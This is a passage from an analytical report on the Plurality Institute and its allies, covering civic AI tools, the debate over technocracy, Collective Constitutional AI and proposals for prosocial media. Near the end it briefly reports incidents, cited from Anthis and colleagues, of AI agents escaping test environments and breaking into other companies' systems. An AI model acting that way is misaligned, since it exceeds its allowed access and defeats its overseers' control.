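BridgingBot seems to belong to the second and third groups. The Zurich case is a good argument for the fourth, proof of humanity, because a label depends on the honesty of whoever runs the bot. Proof of humanity would also work against dishonest operators, though a badly designed check could take away people's anonymity.

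Goldberg and colleagues see a chance to hold constructive conversations at a much larger scale, but warn that LLMs could deepen social divisions without proper governance. They are not neutral observers, since Goldberg works at Jigsaw, which supported BridgingBot, and her co-authors include Audrey Tang, Lisa Schirch and Christopher Small, one of the makers of Polis. The paper is useful for understanding what people close to this work hope for and fear, but it does not test the tools.

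### The February 2025 workshop and the LLM Map

The showcase where Bloomin and Fossett spoke accompanied a workshop for more than seventy researchers and technologists. The institute ran both with the Council on Technology and Social Cohesion, a coalition whose founding members include the Center for Humane Technology, Search for Common Ground and the University of Notre Dame. The council is more broadly interested in how platform design causes harm. It reports in its *blueprint on prosocial tech design governance* that it held 12 workshops with over 450 civil society experts between 2023 and 2025.

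Google.org, Jigsaw and the John Templeton Foundation supported the event. The speakers included staff from Jigsaw and from Remesh, a company that makes software for large group dialogues. Schirch, an institute director who works at Notre Dame, presented with her colleague Kristina Radivojevic. According to the Kroc Institute's *AI for Public Discourse*, Notre Dame students began building a chatbot to answer hate speech in 2022 and had trouble recognising the speech and writing replies that suit the context, the same two problems that BridgingBot faces. In 2025 the university's researchers were still surveying practitioners and collecting data to train better models.

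The workshop also launched the LLM Map, a catalogue of more than 70 tools that use LLMs to improve public discussion. The institute wrote an accompanying report with the council, the Prosocial Design Network and others. It says that the map sorts the tools by "key functional dimensions", but its home page does not list them. Entries that Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mapping LLMs Tools for Public Discourse, Pluralism & Social Cohesion* and related listings reproduce give an idea of the range:

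- One tool posts in toxic threads to model and defend "prosocial pro-democratic norms", as Civic Tech Field Guide quotes the map. This is close to what BridgingBot seems to do.
- The rephrasing assistant by Argyle and colleagues appears as an "empathy assistant".
- The Public Discourse Sandbox, from Notre Dame, gives researchers a place to study how people and AI systems argue with each other, or how AI systems argue among themselves.

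A catalogue like this helps people find each other's work, which suits an organisation that calls itself a hub. The short entries describe what each tool is for, but not how well it works. A published experiment supports the rephrasing assistant, but the other tools may not have similar evidence.

### OpenBallot and the small grants

OpenBallot is the institute's most finished product for the general public, and none of its descriptions mention AI. American ballots can be long, and many voters skip the minor contests. Newspapers, unions, advocacy groups and individuals publish voting guides, but these can be hard to find. OpenBallot collects them in one place, shows them side by side, and lets voters follow the sources they trust and record their own choices. Guide writers can see how many people view and share their guides.

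The app launched in San Francisco with more than 60 guides covering the city's entire ballot, according to Sysiak's launch post in *OpenBallot*. By spring 2026, the team was raising money to cover elections across California, after what Civic Tech Field Guide's *OpenBallot* calls a successful pilot. That description doesn't include the number of users or any measure of success. The institute incubates the project, which relies entirely on donations.

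*Three Tools for Rebuilding Trust in American Elections*, by Darche, Levine and Bloomin, argues that people form lasting beliefs through relationships, so voters will trust recommendations more when they come from neighbours and groups they already know. It lists Peter Darche as a research engineer at the institute and Isaac Levine as a research assistant. The institute reported no employees in 2024, so they may be contractors or later hires.

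The argument for OpenBallot is plausible, but voters who follow only sources they trust will mostly see the views of people who already agree with them, which fits poorly with the institute's aim of cooperation between people who differ. The side-by-side view could counter this if voters also look at guides from people they disagree with, and usage data could show how often they do.

The team also hopes that voters' choices in the app will make polls more accurate, according to OpenBallot's *Helping voters find, create, and share voter guides*. This seems doubtful without careful adjustment, because people who download a voting app are unlikely to resemble the electorate.

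The home page lists no recipients, amounts or finished projects for the institute's micro-grants, so it is unclear what, if anything, they have funded.

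## How do its founders and allies think AI should be governed, and who disagrees?

Weyl, Allen, Tang and their allies write about AI under their own names or through other organisations, so their views are not official positions of the Plurality Institute. They broadly agree that AI should not be controlled by a few companies and that the public should help decide how it behaves. Critics doubt that public input would make a powerful system safe or take much power away from the companies.

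### The 2021 case against "actually existing AI"

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) is the group's fullest argument about AI, published a year before the institute existed. Four of its seven authors, Allen, Evans, Jordan and Weyl, later appeared on the institute's steering committee. The paper criticises what it calls "actually existing AI", the programme that OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory were pursuing. It accepts that the underlying techniques are useful but objects to three commitments behind the programme: competition with humans, autonomy and centralisation.

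On competition, they argue that AI companies choose the least useful target when they try to match people at existing jobs. A machine about as good as a worker puts the worker out of a job and adds little output, whereas a much worse one replaces nobody. They prefer systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which helps medical researchers by doing something people are bad at.

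They also cite an estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70% of the rise in American wage inequality since the 1970s. As they acknowledge, most of that automation came from an older tradition of robotics, so the figure is weak evidence about language models. An AI company could also answer that matching humans is only a step toward machines that far outperform them and bring large gains. Siddarth and colleagues would probably reply that those gains would go to the machines' owners.

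They argue that intelligence is mostly social. People solve hard problems by pooling what they know, and a machine designed to work without people loses that advantage. Such a machine is also more exposed to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone optimises for it. The more freely a system pursues a fixed goal, the more damage it does if the goal is slightly wrong. They would rather build limited systems that stay in close contact with the people they serve.

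They argue that centralisation follows from the other two commitments, because a company that wants an autonomous machine will spend as much as it can on it and involve as few people as possible. They calculate that OpenAI's staff of about 150 directed roughly as much capital per person as the Soviet planning agency did in 1975. The comparison is loose, since the Soviet agency planned a whole economy and OpenAI had competitors. They are more persuasive on their underlying worry, that a small group of planners cannot know what everyone affected by its decisions knows.

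Instead, they propose technology that complements people's abilities, lets people help set its goals, and develops along many paths at once. They decline to name one correct path because doing so would repeat the mistake of centralising. This is consistent, but it makes their programme harder to fund or test than a laboratory's plan to build one very capable model.

### "Reverse alignment"

By July 2026 Weyl and Evans had changed their emphasis. In 2021 they and their co-authors had called the vision of autonomous general intelligence "theoretically unpersuasive and even implausible". *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026) instead starts from the fact that AI's capabilities are advancing far faster than the institutions meant to govern them. A coalition of 23 people contributed to the essay and supported it.

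AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue goals compatible with human values. Weyl and colleagues call this half of a two-sided problem. The other half, "reverse alignment", means changing laws, institutions and skills so that society can use AI safely. Without these changes, they warn, productivity gains could fail to reach workers, AI could produce output that nobody has time to check, and governments could grow more capable without new limits on their power.

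Their section on law gives an example of the last danger. Building a legal case used to take so much effort that a government could pursue only so many people at once. AI removes that limit, so they want permanent records of AI-assisted government decisions and public legal models that help citizens contest them. They also want credentials that prove someone is a real person without revealing who, and payment for the data that AI companies train on. Their proposal closest to the idea of plurality is for AI models that explain an issue from the viewpoints of a user's own groups, such as a union or congregation, and show where those groups agree.

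The essay demands less of AI companies than the 2021 paper, which urged funders to move away from centralised general AI. Weyl and White work for Microsoft and Evans is also a researcher at Google, which may have influenced this. The essay says that institutions get "a tiny fraction" of the money spent on making AI more capable, but doesn't estimate either sum or the cost of its own programme. RadicalxChange's *Reverse Alignment* (2026), which announced an August discussion of the essay with Weyl, Evans and others, instead contrasts the "billions" that go into aligning AI with the "almost nothing" that goes into preparing institutions, also without giving exact figures.

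### Collective Constitutional AI

The most concrete attempt to give the public a say in how a model behaves was an experiment in 2023 by the Collective Intelligence Project, which Siddarth co-founded, and the AI company Anthropic. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report training what they believe was the first language model to follow principles gathered from the public. They produced the principles in five steps:

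1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not do the same for race. The researchers screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI.
2. Participants used a modified version of Polis to vote on how a chatbot should behave. They had to cast 30 votes before adding statements of their own. In total they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
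3. Moderators cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they judged irrelevant.
4. The researchers ranked these by the Polis score, the product of each group's level of agreement. They kept the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

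The lowest score to make the list was 0.723. The participants had split into two groups, so a statement needed the support of at least 72% of each group, or about 85% of each if both supported it equally. Such a high threshold favours principles that hardly anyone opposes.

The moderators removed about three quarters of the statements, compared with a third in Bowling Green. Many of those removed were probably duplicates, but some decisions were more debatable. The moderators rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not do it. An AI agent that can send emails could do it, so today the statement would raise a policy question on which people might well disagree.

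Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, uses a written list of principles called a constitution. The model compares pairs of responses, picks the one that better fits a principle, and learns from those choices. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One constitution was written from the public's statements, and the other was Anthropic's standard version. The two shared about half their ideas, but the public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people.

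| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows are Elo ratings, which rank models by how often people prefer them in head-to-head comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe the models as equivalent, but the standard model had a small and barely significant lead on harmlessness. Its 22-point lead means people would prefer it about 53% of the time.

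The public model showed less bias than the standard model in all nine categories of a social bias test, but it matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well across the whole political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give opinions. The public seems to have asked for an impartial chatbot, and a chatbot that avoids taking sides will match the public's own opinions less closely.

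Anthropic credited this research for a principle on disability rights that it added for its Claude 3 models, released in March 2024. Other researchers have developed related methods. *Chain of Alignment* (2024), for instance, proposes a way to combine the public's wishes with expert knowledge when training a model.

### AI agents that stand in for the public

Surveys like this one take up people's time and cover only what respondents already know about. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tests a possible way around both limits. AI agents interviewed people, then argued on their behalf over how to divide a budget among AI safety priorities. The paper cites Collective Constitutional AI as earlier work, but its process produced budgets and did not train a model, so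 it doesn't confirm or replace the 2023 result.

The 746 participants tried three processes. They generally preferred taking part themselves to having an agent represent them, and preferred an agent to giving their views to a single AI that decided alone. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the worst and best options, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But people who took part directly were talking to four AI agents, so the study can't show how being represented by an agent compares with joining a discussion among humans.

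The researchers also ran 5,947 deliberations with simulated people. An agent got more of what its person wanted if that person told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. The underlying model also affected how well an agent did. In a real consultation, people who knew how to instruct an agent, or could afford a better one, might therefore get more than their share of influence.

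In an earlier round of 1,000 simulated deliberations on open-ended policy, by contrast, every group agreed at the first opportunity, so Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets to create real conflict. This matters for anyone who hopes that AI will reveal common ground, because quick agreement may reflect the models' tendency to agree more than the views of the people they represent.

### Prosocial media

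Tang's recent work with Weyl has been mostly about social media. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), which Tang and Siddarth co-wrote, proposes a platform that would show people how different communities receive each post. *Building A Prosocial Media Ecosystem*, by Weyl, Tang and a third co-author, gives a plainer account. It argues that platforms now hide this information, so people assume a post that is popular in one narrow group reflects general opinion. It proposes adding context rather than removing posts.

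Each post would carry at least one label. A widely accepted post might be labeled "Americans agree on", and a divisive one "Americans are debating", with a link to the other sides of the argument. If members of a church agreed on a post but members of a political party were divided over it, a person who belonged to both would see both labels.

The platform would score each post for each community:

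Score = interest × the larger of (bridging, divisiveness)

A strongly divisive post can therefore score as high as a bridging one. The design is meant to pair it with posts from the other side so that people see a balanced argument, but this formula alone does not guarantee that.

A post's share of someone's feed would depend on its scores in all of that person's communities, how attached the person is to each, and a weight that each community could pay to raise. Suppose someone is equally attached to a church and a city, and the feed has two posts with equal scores, one of interest only to the church and the other only to the city. Each post gets half of the person's attention. If the city pays to triple its weight, its post gets three quarters.

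Most of the money would come from communities, such as local governments, companies and religious organisations, and from individual subscribers. Advertisers could still pay, with a community's consent, and people who made valued posts would earn money or influence. Weyl and his co-authors admit that large, well-organised communities could afford more reach than marginalised ones, and suggest that platforms support new communities until they can pay. They see the government's communications office as the natural representative of a city or country. That would give governments a new way to pay for influence over what citizens see, although members could vote to replace a community's managers.

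No platform appears to have tested the full design. Weyl and colleagues suggest trials on sites like LinkedIn, X and TikTok, and would judge a political platform partly by whether people became better at guessing what other groups believe. TIME reported that the Project Liberty Institute, where Tang is a senior fellow, was investing in services around Bluesky, a rival to X, but that does not test the labels or the payments.

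The plainer account overstates the evidence when it describes the strategies as "proven, tested" in Taiwan. Taiwan used bridging in public consultations, not to rank a commercial feed that communities paid to influence. Community Notes is closer to that use, and Weyl, Evans and White say its notes roughly halve the resharing of posts they appear on, but it does not determine which posts people see in the first place.

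Outside evidence is thin and not very encouraging. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) tested six reforms, including a bridging algorithm, on a simulated platform whose users were language models. The improvements were modest at best, and some reforms made things worse, though real people may behave differently. *CrossWeave* (2026), a working demonstration of an interface that connects a social media thread to the wider range of views on its subject, shows that part of the idea is feasible.

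### The dispute over technocracy

An older argument about experts underlies these proposals. In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, Weyl (2019) attacked the belief that specialists with formal training should run most of public policy and answer to the public only for the results. He argued that every formal model leaves something out and that the people it affects often notice first, but they cannot warn the designers in time if they cannot understand the design. His examples include Brasília, Brazil's planned capital, and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. He wanted experts to choose designs that the public could understand and criticise, even if those designs were less "optimal".

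Weyl aimed part of the essay at the rationalist community, an online movement devoted to better reasoning that had produced much of the early work on AI risk. Scott Alexander, one of its best-known writers, replied in 2021 with *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He pointed out that experts had also imposed vaccination and school desegregation against fierce popular opposition. He added that Weyl's examples of bad technocracy did not fit Weyl's own definition, because Robert Moses, who rebuilt much of New York, had no training in planning, and nobody tested Brasília against an alternative before building it.

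Alexander mainly argued that rigid rules can protect people from experts' biases. A short formula for drawing voting districts leaves little room for cheating and is open to anyone's inspection, while a committee that relies on its judgement can hide almost anything. Elections also follow a rigid rule, because officials count votes rather than decide which side has the better supporters.

In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded he knew too little about the rationalists. He said his essay partly criticized his own work, since he designs such rules for a living. He said he objected only to adopting them without a public conversation in terms that outsiders accept. He also rejected some of the counterexamples, noting that desegregation followed decades of activism by ordinary people.

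Alexander was right that "technocracy" lumps together too many things, but Weyl's reply leaves a narrower and stronger claim, that the public should be able to understand the rules that govern it. Some of Weyl's later designs do badly by that standard. Few Gitcoin donors could explain how connection-oriented quadratic funding divides the money, and few users of a prosocial platform could work out why a post ranked first. The proposed labels would help by telling users what the system had concluded, but they wouldn't explain how it reached that conclusion.

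### Would public input make AI safe?

A model may not follow its principles, even if they are good ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not directly measure whether their model obeyed its constitution, and that they left it to the model to settle conflicts between principles. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, similarly criticizes this line of work because nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a specific principle.

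The gap matters more as AI systems gain the ability to act. Anthis and colleagues report many incidents in which groups of AI agents escaped test environments and got into other companies' systems. A more representative constitution would not have prevented these incidents if the agents were ignoring the rules they already had.

In 2019, Weyl rejected the question of how to align AI, comparing it to asking how to make a brilliant dictator serve the public. He argued that the problem is insoluble as alignment researchers pose it, because no small group can write down everything that matters to everyone. He thought society should instead prevent any person or machine from gaining a dictator's power.

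This is a good argument against building such a system, but it doesn't help much if someone builds one anyway. A less powerful system can also disobey. Weyl seems to have moved somewhat closer to his critics since then, as the 2026 essay says that alignment researchers have "rightly" focused on making AI pursue goals compatible with human values.

Alexander made a related complaint about Daron Acemoglu, an economist and co-author of *How AI Fails Us*. In a July 2021 post (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2021), he accused Acemoglu of arguing in a newspaper article that AI cannot be dangerous later because it is dangerous now. The criticism applies less well to *How AI Fails Us*, which predicts that present harms will get worse and lead to dangerous long-term futures.

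### Who keeps the power?

The other main objection is that consultation can make a company look accountable without making it so. Siddarth and her co-authors gave this warning themselves in 2021, when they compared work on AI ethics to diversifying the French aristocracy before the Revolution. They said such work could do harm if it made the existing programme look more legitimate.

Two years later Siddarth helped lead Collective Constitutional AI, which is open to the same criticism. Anthropic's researchers helped run the study, the company's existing constitution determined how many ideas the public's version could contain, and the company could choose how much of the result to use.

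Huang and colleagues reply in part by listing the decisions they had to make and publishing the anonymised votes and code, so that others can check or challenge their choices. This is more open than most companies are, but it gives the public no power to make Anthropic act. vTaiwan had the same weakness, but voters can remove a government that ignores them.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI, but objects that it amounts to a kind of majority rule. The Polis score partly addresses this objection by requiring support from both opinion groups. But this doesn't protect minorities too small or scattered to form their own group, which must include most minorities when 1,002 people are divided into only two groups.

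Some critics, including the economics writer Noah Smith, doubt that society can redirect AI at all. In his Noahpinion review of *Power and Progress*, a later book that Acemoglu co-wrote, Smith finds little support for its claim that society can push entrepreneurs to help workers instead of replacing them. The best counterexample from Weyl's circle is ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which the US government funded and researchers developed through open, shared standards. But ARPANET began as a public project, whereas private companies already own the leading AI models and have strong reasons to keep control of them.
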